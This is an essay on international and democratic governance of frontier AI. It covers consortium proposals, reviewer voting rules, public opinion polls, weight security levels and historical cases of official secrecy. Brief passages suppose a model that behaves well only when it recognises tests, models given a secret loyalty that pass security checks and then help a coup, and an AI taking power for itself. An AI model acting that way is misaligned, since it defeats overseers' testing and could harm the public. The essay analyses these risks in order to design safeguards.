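Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose that a single consortium be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. They think testing models after training is too late, because a model might become dangerous during training. Cloud companies in member countries would therefore block any outside training run above a set limit. The proposed limit was 10²⁴ calculations, about a twentieth of Belfield's estimate for GPT-4, so nobody outside MAGIC could have trained a model like GPT-4.

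MAGIC would keep its systems at an extremely secure site with no internet connection, possibly in Singapore. Its researchers would first try to build provably safe models as capable as existing ones, and would move on to more capable models only if they succeeded. At first, member states would receive scientific results, such as medical discoveries, once the consortium had checked that they were safe to share.

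Under the version in *Taking control* (2023), work would go ahead once "world leaders and AI experts" had judged it safe and beneficial. That leaves open who would prevail if a president wanted a system the experts distrusted. Hausenloy and colleagues also see a conflict between including everyone and keeping secrets. They would let many countries join the ban on outside development but limit the most sensitive research to a few people.

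The MAGIC proposal doesn't address whether governments would agree to it. It acknowledges that safer models may be less capable, which would give anyone outside the ban an advantage. It also acknowledges that the computing limit would have to fall as algorithms improved. Safety research could also backfire. If MAGIC found a way to get the same performance from a smaller model and the method leaked, others could use it to make the largest models more powerful.

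A joint project could instead come after a period of restraint. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes restricting frontier development first and lists a globally monitored project as one possible condition for lifting the limits. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) finds that such a project could better balance safety research and speed. But it would need coordination that may be unprecedented, and it could become powerful relative to any single member.

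A narrower monopoly might be easier to accept. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) includes a proposal to limit only the most dangerous abilities, especially the ability to do AI research, while encouraging helpful ones such as forecasting. Companies would keep more of their business and rivals would have less reason to race, but developers may not be able to separate the two kinds of ability.

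### A month to negotiate

Governments may not want any of these institutions until AI alarms them. MacAskill's plan for that moment, in the same Forethought series, is an international convention that would begin when AI crossed agreed capability thresholds. The United States would promise in advance to pause frontier development for one month. An expert panel, guided by technical tests and economic indicators, would decide when AI had crossed the thresholds.

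Other countries that verifiably paused could send delegates. The convention would draft treaties on further AI development, new weapons, resources in space and the protection of democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police. MacAskill expects the United States to have the final say, but he wants the convention to happen before any country becomes too powerful for others to bargain with. He assumes the American lead would be longer than a month, so the United States would still be ahead after the pause. But the pause would give rivals another month to try to steal the weights.

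A month is very little time for so many treaties. Intelsat's members needed more than two years to agree on the text of their permanent arrangement, and almost two more to bring it into force. MacAskill replies that negotiators could do much of the work in advance and that governments could extend the pause. But the convention would probably still be better at settling a few well-prepared questions than at designing a new institution. Its usefulness also depends on how fast AI advances. The delegates might arrive too late if AI leapt ahead within days, and ordinary diplomacy could handle the issues if progress took decades.

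### What another opinion is worth

Joint decisions should prevent some mistakes, but how many depends on the voting rule. The table compares five rules, assuming that each reviewer independently objects to 60 per cent of unsafe systems and, by mistake, to 10 per cent of safe ones. The last is MacAskill's rule for major decisions, which requires approval from the United States and at least five of the other eight founders. This version leaves out votes held by later members.

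| Rule | Unsafe systems blocked | Safe systems blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 60% | 10% |
| Any one of three can release | 21.6% | 0.1% |
| Two of three must object | 64.8% | 2.8% |
| Each of three has a veto | 93.6% | 27.1% |
| Intelsat-style rule with nine founders | 93.1% | 10.5% |

With three vetoes, an unsafe system gets through only if all three reviewers miss the danger, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4 per cent. But a safe system also needs three approvals, which it gets only 72.9 per cent of the time. Requiring two objections to block a system avoids most of these false alarms but catches few more dangers than a single reviewer would.

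If any one of the three reviewers can release a system, almost four in five unsafe systems get out, because one reviewer's mistake is enough. This is the unilateralist's curse, and it occurs even though the reviewers are no more reckless than before. MacAskill's rule blocks nearly as many unsafe systems as three vetoes do, and far fewer safe ones.

These results assume that the reviewers make independent mistakes, but close allies might make the same ones. If they all relied on the developer's test results, or if the model recognised the tests and behaved well during them, they would probably all miss the same danger. Three reviewers who always agreed would block no more unsafe systems than one. If they shared a judgement in half of all cases and judged independently in the rest, three vetoes would block 76.8 per cent of unsafe systems instead of 93.6 per cent.

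Shared interests can do even more damage. The founders of an Intelsat-style project would all profit from deploying its models. Suppose this made each of three reviewers object to only 30 per cent of unsafe systems. If each reviewer had a veto, together they would block 65.7 per cent. If two objections were required, they would block only 21.6 per cent, less than one of these reviewers would block alone. A project would therefore gain more from a reviewer with its own tests and no share of the profits than from another investor with a vote.

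### Problems with the designs

Each additional veto makes deadlock more likely. If all nine founders had a veto, and each independently and wrongly objected to 10 per cent of safe systems, they would block 61 per cent of safe systems. Belfield avoids this by leaving decisions to Washington, and MacAskill by letting allies vote down only major decisions, but both give up some outside control. Intelsat's solution, lowering the voting threshold after 60 days, would be risky for safety decisions because a member that wanted to release a doubtful model could wait for the lower threshold.

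Joint projects may also hire and buy too slowly. Belfield notes that the F-35 fighter programme, his closest model for the partnership, is notorious for running late and over budget. Governments usually take longer than companies to buy equipment, so he suggests ordering the next generation of chips in advance.

Hiring may be harder to fix. Many secure government sites admit only citizens, who must answer questions about their finances and drug use and work in cramped, windowless rooms. AI researchers with other offers might refuse these conditions, and the countries in a multinational project would have to agree on whose citizens to trust. Delay could become dangerous if it let a less careful developer catch up.

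Belfield's partnership could eventually reduce about four frontier projects to one. A monopoly might repeat an error for years without skilled competitors to expose it. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety. They suggest that MAGIC could be a network of fewer than ten labs, each choosing its own scientific direction, though this would make security harder. Belfield would have his international inspectors oversee the partnership as a separate check.

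China is a problem for every design. Belfield excludes it because he considers the risk of espionage unacceptable, though he would share some information with Beijing and might allow inspections. MacAskill would invite China to join later, with a minority of the votes. To make that easier, he would leave Taiwan out of the founding group despite its importance to chip production. But China would have to stop its own frontier training and join a project that the United States largely controlled. If China refused, the project would have no real monopoly, and the project's very large training runs might push China to speed up. A project led by the United Nations would be more likely to include China, but MacAskill thinks it would be less feasible and would require more concessions to authoritarian governments.

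Rendall and colleagues think that an international monopoly would face some of the same obstacles as earlier plans for international control of atomic energy. They are more hopeful about joint research on AI safety, which could succeed even if everything else failed. Whoever built superintelligence first would then be more likely to know how to make it safe. Rival countries could do some of this research without sharing weights or agreeing on who may build what. They would still have to decide which results to publish, since some safety methods could also make dangerous models more capable.

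## The case for giving the public a say

An AI project run by nine governments could still take a risk that most people in those nine countries would refuse. Supporters of democratic participation offer three reasons to give the public some power over such decisions. People who bear a risk judge it differently from people who profit from it. A large group can sometimes judge better than any of its members. And leaders find it harder to abuse power when they need many people's cooperation.

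### Who profits and who bears the risk

Suppose releasing a model would earn a company $10 billion but carried a 1 per cent chance of an accident that cost the public $2 trillion. On average, the release would cost the public $20 billion. Even if the company had to pay for accidents, it would go bankrupt once it had lost everything it was worth. If it was worth $500 billion, its own average loss would be only $5 billion, and the release would still look profitable.

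A security agency has a different bias, because politicians would blame its officials if China got ahead, but nobody would thank them for preventing an accident.

Voters have biases too. Many would benefit from new medicines or cheaper services, and many of the people an American model could harm live abroad and have no vote in the United States. Surveys can therefore help show whether the public would be more cautious.

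The largest recent survey comes from Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models. YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over online between 1 November and 11 December 2025, and 71 per cent wanted the government to be involved in developing and regulating AI. Respondents also picked three measures that would keep AI development in humanity's interest. The most popular was making companies legally liable for harm, at 47 per cent, followed by putting safety ahead of growth, at 44 per cent, while 27 per cent chose slowing development down. Anthropic has an interest in the answers, because it sells AI and wants the government to require independent safety tests.

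Other pollsters have asked more directly about safety and speed. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) describes a 2025 Gallup survey, and *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News survey. Three more polls followed in September 2026, after that summer's AI hacking incidents: a Reuters/Ipsos poll in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and an AP-NORC poll described in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026).

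| Survey | Who answered | Cautious answer | Opposite answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup (Vigers and Lall) | US adults, 2025 | Keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if development is slower: 80% | Develop AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules: 9% |
| Fox News (Balara) | Registered voters, December 2025 | Develop AI carefully to manage the risks: about 80% | Advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China: about 20% |
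| Reuters/Ipsos (The Straits Times) | 1,277 adults, four days to 20 September 2026 | Safe and responsible development matters more: 73% | Staying ahead of the world matters more: 23% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 1,202 adults, 24–27 September 2026 | Require independent safety standards, even if they slow development: 86% | Oppose this: 9% |
| AP-NORC (Labow) | 2,140 adults, 24–28 September 2026 | AI is developing too quickly: 64% | AI is developing too slowly: 8% |

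These majorities cross party lines. In the Gallup survey, 88 per cent of Democrats and 79 per cent of Republicans wanted to keep the rules.

But people give up nothing when they choose safety in a survey. Gallup's question didn't specify how much slower development would be or which rules would apply. Someone might accept a two-month delay to check whether a model helps people make biological weapons, but refuse a five-year delay to a cancer drug.

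Most Americans also want their country to lead in AI. In the Gallup survey, 79 per cent thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, and in Quinnipiac's, 69 per cent thought it important to stay ahead of China. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) notes that it is unclear how they would rank this against safety. In a survey of 2,051 adults reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), people wanted AI development to slow down but also to go faster than China's.

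The Reuters/Ipsos poll did ask people to choose between the two goals, and they chose safety by a margin of 50 points. But a government still can't tell from that result whether voters would give up six months of its lead or all of it.

In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI (*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Each proposal aimed to strengthen either people's safety or technological innovation, came from either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally, so people had to weigh several things at once. Because these features varied at random, the researchers could measure how much each one affected people's choices.

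People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation, a gap about four times as large as for either of the other features. That figure understates the preference because both proposals had the same aim in about 43 per cent of pairs. Where the aims differed, an estimated 60 per cent of people chose safety, a clear majority but a much narrower one than Gallup's 80 to 9. The questions were different, and careless answers may explain part of the difference in results, but a direct question about safety probably makes the public look more united than it is.

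Respondents preferred safety in every country, although the result in China wasn't statistically significant. Chinese respondents wanted national rules more than international ones, and Americans had no clear preference. International participation is therefore least popular in China and the United States, the two countries whose cooperation it needs most.

The same experiment provides some support for the argument about incentives. People with high incomes, more education and managerial or professional jobs preferred safety less strongly than everyone else. They may accept more risk because they expect to gain more from AI, but they may just be more optimistic. Anthropic found that people who used AI every day at home and at work were less keen to slow it down. But 74 per cent of them wanted the government involved, about the same share as in the whole population.

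People who want more caution also do not necessarily want to make the decisions themselves. In Anthropic's survey, 43 per cent trusted independent experts to decide how companies develop and use AI, compared with 20 per cent for the federal government, 20 per cent for international bodies and 15 per cent for AI companies. A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that people preferred scientific organisations and national regulators over companies to determine how advanced AI is developed.

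These answers offer little support for control by security agencies either. Anthropic asked about government involvement in eight areas, including national security. Most people wanted the government to have more than a minimal role in only two of them, privacy and child safety.

### What a crowd can know

The public's own judgement may be valuable even if the public prefers experts. The best-known argument for this is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes a question with two possible answers, one of them right, and voters who judge independently and have the same chance of being right. If that chance is above 50 per cent, adding voters makes the majority more reliable, and a large enough group is almost always right, but if the chance is below 50 per cent, such a group is almost always wrong.

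With three voters who are each right 55 per cent of the time, the chance that all three are right is 0.55³, or 16.6 per cent. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.55² × 0.45, or 40.8 per cent. Together these make the majority right 57.5 per cent of the time. For any odd number of voters n, each right with probability p, the calculation adds up

C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

for every k from (n + 1)/2 to n, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n.

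| Voters | Majority right if each voter is right 55% of the time | Majority right if each voter is right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 3 | 57.5% | 42.5% |
| 11 | 63% | 37% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

But a few well-informed people can match a crowd. A majority of five specialists who are each right 70 per cent of the time would also be right about 84 per cent of the time, if they too judged independently. So the theorem doesn't show that the public knows better than experts. The public is more useful when the experts all work for the same agency or share the same blind spot.

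Real voters are not independent, because they read the same news and listen to the same politicians. Suppose 20 of the 101 voters copied a news report that was right 55 per cent of the time. Each voter would be as reliable as before, but the majority would be right only about 59 per cent of the time instead of 84.

Technical ignorance does less damage than a shared mistake. On a yes-or-no question, people who know nothing and guess are right half the time, and their errors tend to cancel out. But a convincing false claim about what a model can do might make most people more likely to be wrong than right, and then a large group of voters is more likely to choose the wrong answer than a small one.

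People may not notice that this has happened to them. Gallup (2026) found that 68 per cent of Americans considered themselves very or somewhat knowledgeable about AI, up from 60 per cent a year earlier. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026), a survey of 5,154 adults, suggests that using AI increases people's confidence considerably faster than their knowledge.

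Whoever writes a survey question can also change which side wins by changing the options. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters, in which 57 per cent preferred banning a local data centre to allowing one with no AI-specific rules. Support for the ban fell to 38 per cent, and the ban lost, when the alternative was a data centre with mandatory safeguards. Voters could reasonably give both answers. A majority supported federal oversight of advanced AI under all eight wordings tested, but support ranged from 59 to 78 per cent and was lowest for national-security testing of the most capable models.

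Citizens' panels try to address these problems. Organisers usually invite a large random group, then choose from the volunteers so that the panel matches the population in age, sex, education and other traits. Members spend several days questioning experts who disagree with each other and talking in small groups. They can also ask for an option the organisers left out.

Discussion makes the members less independent, though. If a witness misleads the panel, everyone hears the same mistake, and confident members may sway the rest. Organisers can let opposing sides choose witnesses, or run several panels separately and compare their conclusions. They can do less about the fact that people who decline the invitation may differ from those who accept.

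Panels are also better suited to some questions than others. Specialists with a laboratory are more likely to find the right answer to a factual question, such as whether a model can help a novice make a virus. Technical expertise can't settle whether a 1 per cent chance of disaster is worth faster medical progress. Condorcet's theorem doesn't apply to that question, but the people who would live with the result have as good a claim to decide it as any scientist or general.

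### When leaders no longer need followers

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers held back, citizens crowded around the building, and the legislators who got inside voted to end martial law, which lasted about six hours. Yoon commanded the army, but he needed many people to carry out his orders.

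Very capable AI could make those people unnecessary. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, describe three ways in which a few people might use it to take over even an established democracy:

- A president or general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obeyed only him.
- The head of an AI project could give its models a secret loyalty. They would pass the army's security tests, then help that person seize power once they were running its weapons.
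- A small group could keep the best models to itself and use their skill at hacking, strategy and persuasion to gain power gradually.

These forecasts are about systems that nobody has built yet, and armies would have to hand over a great many jobs to machines before a soldier's refusal stopped mattering. But the argument exposes a weakness in Aschenbrenner's trust in the military chain of command, because generals can refuse illegal orders only while the orders still go through them.

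Forethought, which also published the coup report, explains how merging all Western AGI work would increase the danger. A merger would leave fewer outsiders able to expose wrongdoing. The merged project would have more resources than any company has now and less reason to sell its best models, so everyone else would have weaker AI. It would also be closer to the government, because it wouldn't have to share the president's attention with rival companies. A separate company can at least refuse the government's terms, as Anthropic did in its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon.

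The project's founders could write rules to prevent this, such as letting many companies adapt and sell its models, or forbidding it to lobby politicians or invest in the media. Forethought doubts that such rules would last. Competing companies sell access to their models because they need the money to survive, but a single project would do so only while the rules required it, and it might become powerful enough to ignore them.

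Forethought says its tentative case against a merger could be wrong in several ways. The government might be able to protect one project from spies but not several. Regulation might fail to stop Western companies from racing each other. China might have too few chips to speed up in response, in which case a merger would give the United States a longer lead and more time for safety work. The conclusion also depends on how likely different disasters are. Forethought puts the risk of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10 per cent, and someone who thinks it is much higher might accept a greater risk of dictatorship to reduce it.

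A coup could also make an AI takeover more likely. In a discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one reader pointed out that plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them and couldn't easily use people to control it. An AI system with goals of its own could then take power for itself.

Forethought thinks the difference between a good and a bad single project matters more than the choice between one project and several. In one compromise, a central project would do only the initial training and safety testing, then share its near-best models with several companies. In another, the companies would stay separate but need a central body's approval to train significantly more capable AI.

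Surveys and citizens' panels would do little to stop a coup, since the plotters could ignore them. The risk of a coup is a stronger argument for a legislature that can cut off a project's money and for independent auditors who can search its models for secret loyalties.

### Elections and secret oversight

The public has some say over security-led development, as its defenders can point out, because voters elect the government that directs the agencies. But voters have to judge that government on everything it does, not just on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 31 per cent of adults approved of President Trump's handling of AI. Asked which party would handle it better, 39 per cent trusted neither.

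Even large majorities may not get the law they want. A bill usually needs 60 of the 100 senators to overcome a filibuster, the procedure that lets a minority block a vote. If the president vetoes it, supporters need 67 senators and 290 members of the House. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and wants AI development to slow down, thinks supporters of an AI bill could probably get 60 votes in the Senate but would struggle to override a veto.

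Majorities can also be wrong. Wiblin expects that a severe AI accident could make the public so angry that politicians would treat interference with AI companies as good in itself. Many of the legislators writing the new rules would know little about AI.

Secret information can mislead a majority as well. In October 2002, Congress authorised war with Iraq after American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Most Americans supported the invasion the following March. Legislators and the public relied on the same mistaken source, so their agreement was little evidence that the judgment was right. The Senate intelligence committee did not report until July 2004, 16 months into the war, that the agencies had overstated much of their evidence.

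The congressional intelligence committees are the main answer to the worry that secret programmes escape democratic control. Their members can see secret documents, question officials and influence budgets. Congress had much less oversight of the Manhattan Project. In 1943, Senator Harry Truman was investigating waste in military spending when the war secretary asked him to stop looking into a secret plant. Truman agreed, and learned the full story only after he became president. The Senate set up its permanent intelligence committee in 1976 and the House followed in 1977, after investigators found that agencies had opened Americans' mail and plotted to assassinate foreign leaders.

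The congressional intelligence committees have a mixed record. The CIA began using waterboarding and other brutal interrogation methods in 2002, but at first briefed only the committees' leaders. The Senate committee's other members learned about the programme in September 2006, on the day President Bush revealed it to the public. Committee staff later reviewed more than six million pages of CIA records, and the committee concluded that the agency had given Congress inaccurate information. The CIA disputed parts of this. The committee published its summary in December 2014, and Congress restricted interrogation methods by law the next year, 13 years after the programme began.

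Knowing about a programme isn't always enough either. In March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the committee, publicly asked the director of national intelligence whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. The director answered "No, sir". Wyden knew that the agency was collecting their phone records, but he couldn't say so because the programme was classified. The contractor Edward Snowden leaked it three months later, and Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015.

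These cases probably make the committees look worse than they are, because an agency that drops a bad plan after a closed hearing has no reason to announce it. But the delays would be a serious problem for frontier AI, which can change a lot in a few months.

Congress can question AI companies in public. Wiblin suggests asking their staff under oath which models they are training, how much computing power they use and whether they have hidden embarrassing safety tests. If a security agency ran the same work, many of the answers would be secret. A committee could still hear them behind closed doors, but it would need its own AI specialists to judge whether they were complete, and its members might not be allowed to tell voters what they learned.

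## What secrecy protects and what it hides

Some of the information that legislators want from an AI project would also help a thief. A company that runs a model on its own computers can refuse dangerous requests, watch for suspicious users and close their accounts. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without these controls. Thiergart (2025) points out in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, that the thief can also remove the safety training that teaches a model to refuse. Bengio and colleagues add that thieves don't face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that push companies towards caution.

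A stolen model is also cheap to run. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cites a reported cost of $78 million for training GPT-4 and puts the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The thief would need to know the model's architecture (how its parts fit together) but might be able to work it out from the weights.

The risk of theft is the best argument for keeping outsiders away. A foreign veto or a citizens' panel can restrain only the model's owner. If each added participant makes theft more likely, participation could put the model in the hands of someone who answers to none of the participants.

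### Five levels of security

RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry, then defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the protections |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, basic encryption |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
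| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

The number of independent layers of defence rises from two at SL3 to eight at SL5. In 2024, RAND said SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. Its experts disagreed most about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a state that had made theft a top priority.

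*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) estimates that such a state might assign the equivalent of 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, to work for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. The draft standard would keep the weights in sealed-off parts of the network called enclaves and physically limit how fast data could leave. At a limit of, say, 100 kilobytes a second, copying two terabytes of weights would take 231 days, while sending out a one-megabyte test report would take ten seconds. Such a limit hinders thieves much more than inspectors, although RAND's experts disagreed about whether it would work without crippling normal use.

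Companies don't publish their security levels, so outsiders have to estimate them. In May 2025, Thiergart guessed that most leading labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with some well behind. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an undated analysis, puts them at roughly SL3, which isn't designed to stop states. Thiergart and colleagues want labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

One reason for the gap is that a company pays for its own security but gets only part of the benefit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind's policy, which recommends roughly SL4 for a model that could fully automate the work of AI research teams, but stresses that the whole field must adopt it. If a rival's equally capable model is easy to steal, a company that secures its own slows its work for little benefit. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*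 (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) concludes that Washington must treat lab security as a national security responsibility, not a private business decision. That is a good argument for making the government set the security standard and help companies meet it, but it doesn't show that the people guarding a model should also decide whether it is safe to release.

Bengio and colleagues found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights up to December 2025. RAND counts one or arguably two cases in which a leading model leaked. In both, the developer had given the weights to someone else. In 2023, someone posted Meta's LLaMA online within days of Meta sharing it with approved researchers. The other model came from the French company Mistral, which blamed the leak on an employee of a customer with early access.

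Ideas are harder to guard than model weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give away a valuable technique. In October 2026, police arrested an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room, according to Mint's *AI national security threat*. Limiting data transfer speeds, which helps protect weights, would not have prevented the alleged recording.

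### Ten copies instead of one

Suppose each site that holds the weights has a 2 per cent chance of having them stolen in any year. With ten sites and independent risks, the chance of no theft in a year is 0.98¹⁰, or 81.7 per cent, so the chance of at least one theft is 18.3 per cent.

Real sites are not fully independent. If all ten used the same software, and a single flaw opened either all of them or none, the overall risk would still be 2 per cent. But partners may differ in how careful they are. If nine sites had a 2 per cent risk and the tenth had a 10 per cent risk, the overall chance of theft would rise to 25 per cent.

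The result changes a lot if the partners don't get the weights. The table assumes one developer and nine partners. Each partner adds a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of helping a thief reach the weights if it can test the model online, or 0.01 per cent if it only reads results. Nobody has measured these risks, so the numbers only illustrate the comparison.

| What the nine partners receive | Chance of theft in one year | Chance over five years |
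|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% | 9.6% |
| Test results | 2.1% | 10.0% |
| Online access for testing | 2.9% | 13.6% |
| A copy of the weights | 18.3% | 63.6% |

Even if online testing were five times as risky as the table assumes, the yearly risk would be about 6 per cent, a third of the risk from giving everyone a copy.

Access to a model without its weights still carries a risk, because people can copy some of the model's abilities by training another model on its answers, a technique called distillation. According to NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), six Chinese companies extracted billions of tokens from American models through commercial services and resellers, not safety tests. An evaluator who asked 20,000 questions and received 500-token answers would collect 10 million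 tokens, or 1 per cent of a billion. Testing an unreleased model requires more care because its answers aren't already on sale, but the developer can limit the number of questions an evaluator asks and record them.

Joint ownership is harder to protect than joint testing. MacAskill's Intelsat-style project would divide the encrypted weights so that a thief needed shares from six of nine founders. If each founder independently had a 2 per cent chance of losing its share, the chance of losing six or more would be about one in 200 million. But the data centre running the decrypted model would still have a 2 per cent risk of theft. Half of the project's computing power would also be outside the United States. Thiergart and colleagues would instead keep each enclave in one building and send any large transfer between enclaves on encrypted disks, which they admit might rule out training a model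 across distant sites.

Merging several national projects into one would remove some targets. But Davidson and Hadshar point out in a Forethought note that a large enough project could have more staff and buildings to protect than the smaller ones combined. It might also attract serious attacks earlier, before its defences were ready. They think a merger is more likely to keep model weights from minor thieves than from China, which has more skill and would have a stronger motive.

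### Klaus Fuchs

The Manhattan Project was secret and multinational, and Soviet intelligence thoroughly penetrated it. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist, fled to Britain in 1933, joined its atomic bomb research in 1941 and soon began passing secrets to the Soviets. He went to the United States with a British team in December 1943 and reached Los Alamos, where the project designed its bombs, in August 1944. The Americans relied on Britain's assurance that he was trustworthy.

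By June 1945, a month before the plutonium bomb was first tested, Fuchs had given his courier a detailed description of it. The first Soviet bomb, which exploded on 29 August 1949, was nearly a copy. Fuchs confessed only in January 1950. David Holloway, in his history *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), judges that Soviet scientists could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spying, which suggests that espionage saved them two or three years.

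Fuchs's case supports the worry about partners, because one country's poor vetting exposed everyone's work. But Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, both American citizens, also spied at Los Alamos, so a purely American project would have leaked too. Fuchs also helped design the bomb and knew how it worked. An inspector who knew only the size of the explosion would have had much less to pass on.

The Manhattan Project's secrecy also kept information from the wrong people. Stalin had been receiving reports on the bomb for years before President Truman got a full briefing in April 1945. Wiblin, like Harris and Harris, thinks something similar may be happening in AI. If China is stealing weights from American companies, it has more access to frontier models than the US government does.

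### Fallout before and after Castle Bravo

After the war, the US Atomic Energy Commission both tested nuclear weapons and told the public how safe the tests were. It began exploding bombs in Nevada in January 1951. Within days, radioactive snow fell on Rochester, New York, where Kodak made photographic film that radiation could ruin. Kodak complained, and the commission agreed to warn film manufacturers about future fallout.

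It gave no such warnings to families whose children drank milk from cows that had eaten contaminated grass. The milk contained radioactive iodine, which collects in the thyroid gland. An estimate that the US National Academies reviewed in 1999 put the eventual number of extra thyroid cancers at between 11,300 and 212,000. This iodine loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so if parents had known about the contamination, they could have avoided much of the danger by using powdered milk for a few weeks.

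On 1 March 1954, the commission tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. It exploded with the force of 15 million tonnes of TNT, about two and a half times what its designers expected, and fallout covered inhabited islands more than 150 kilometres away. The Americans took about two days to evacuate the people of Rongelap. On 11 March, the commission announced that the islanders had no burns and were well. Within days, burns appeared on many of them and their hair began to fall out.

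The public learned more from a Japanese fishing boat. It had been outside the danger zone the Americans had announced, but all 23 crew members came home sick, and one died that September. Japanese scientists analysed the ash on the deck and published their results. The commission didn't publish a general account of the fallout until 15 February 1955, when it said that Bravo had seriously contaminated about 18,000 square kilometres. For most of a year, Americans had been planning for nuclear war without an official explanation of how far away fallout could kill people.

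The commission had a military reason for its silence, since the ash contained clues to the bomb's design. Outside physicists used the Japanese results to work out that much of the energy came from splitting ordinary uranium. But Soviet aircraft could collect debris from the atmosphere, so the silence hid the danger from people downwind without reliably hiding the design clues from the Soviet Union.

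Once people knew about fallout, they began to measure it themselves. From 1958, volunteers in St Louis collected baby teeth, which scientists tested for radioactive strontium. In a 1963 treaty, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, though they continued testing them underground. Public anger contributed to the treaty, as did the governments' wish to reduce tensions after the Cuban missile crisis.

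### Bombs that might go off by accident

On 24 January 1961, an American B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One went through most of the steps needed to explode. In a secret 1969 memo, a safety engineer at Sandia, the laboratory that designs the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, wrote that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. The journalist Eric Schlosser obtained the memo while researching *Command and Control* (2013), and it became public 52 years after the accident.

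Sandia's engineers also found that a fire could char a bomb's circuit boards and let electricity flow around the safety switches. They designed a "strong link" that blocked electricity unless it received a unique signal, and a "weak link" that failed early in a fire and left the bomb unable to explode. In November 1974, Glenn Fowler, a Sandia vice president, formally urged the government to fix or restrict the older weapons.

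The first bomb with the new system entered service in 1977, but the Air Force kept older weapons on bombers that were ready to take off. In September 1980, one of those bombers burned for hours in North Dakota with nuclear missiles on board, and a steady wind kept the flames away from them. The defence secretary took these missiles off the bombers in June 1990, more than 15 years after Fowler's letter and weeks after the *Washington Post* reported the engineers' concerns.

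Secrecy caused only part of the delay. The Air Force knew about the problem, but it wanted to spend its money on new weapons and worried that extra safety devices might make a bomb fail in wartime. Secrecy kept the argument from legislators and people living near the bases, who would have weighed the risks differently. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan found that fear of blame and restrictions on information stopped military organisations from learning from each other's accidents.

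No American nuclear weapon has ever produced a nuclear explosion by accident, and defenders of the system can cite that record. It is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the outcomes at Goldsboro and in North Dakota depended partly on luck.

### What the operators at Chernobyl didn't know

Control rods slow a nuclear reactor by absorbing neutrons, the particles that keep its chain reaction going. In the Soviet RBMK reactor, a section of graphite hung below each rod. As a fully raised rod came down, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the reactor. Since graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, lowering the rods for an emergency shutdown could briefly increase the power there.

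*INSAG-7*, a 1992 report by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency, reports that Soviet specialists observed this effect in 1983 while starting up a reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania. They warned the responsible organisations and discussed remedies, but nobody changed the rods in time or properly explained the danger to the operators. A 1975 accident at a similar reactor near Leningrad was an earlier warning, but its lessons didn't reach other plants.

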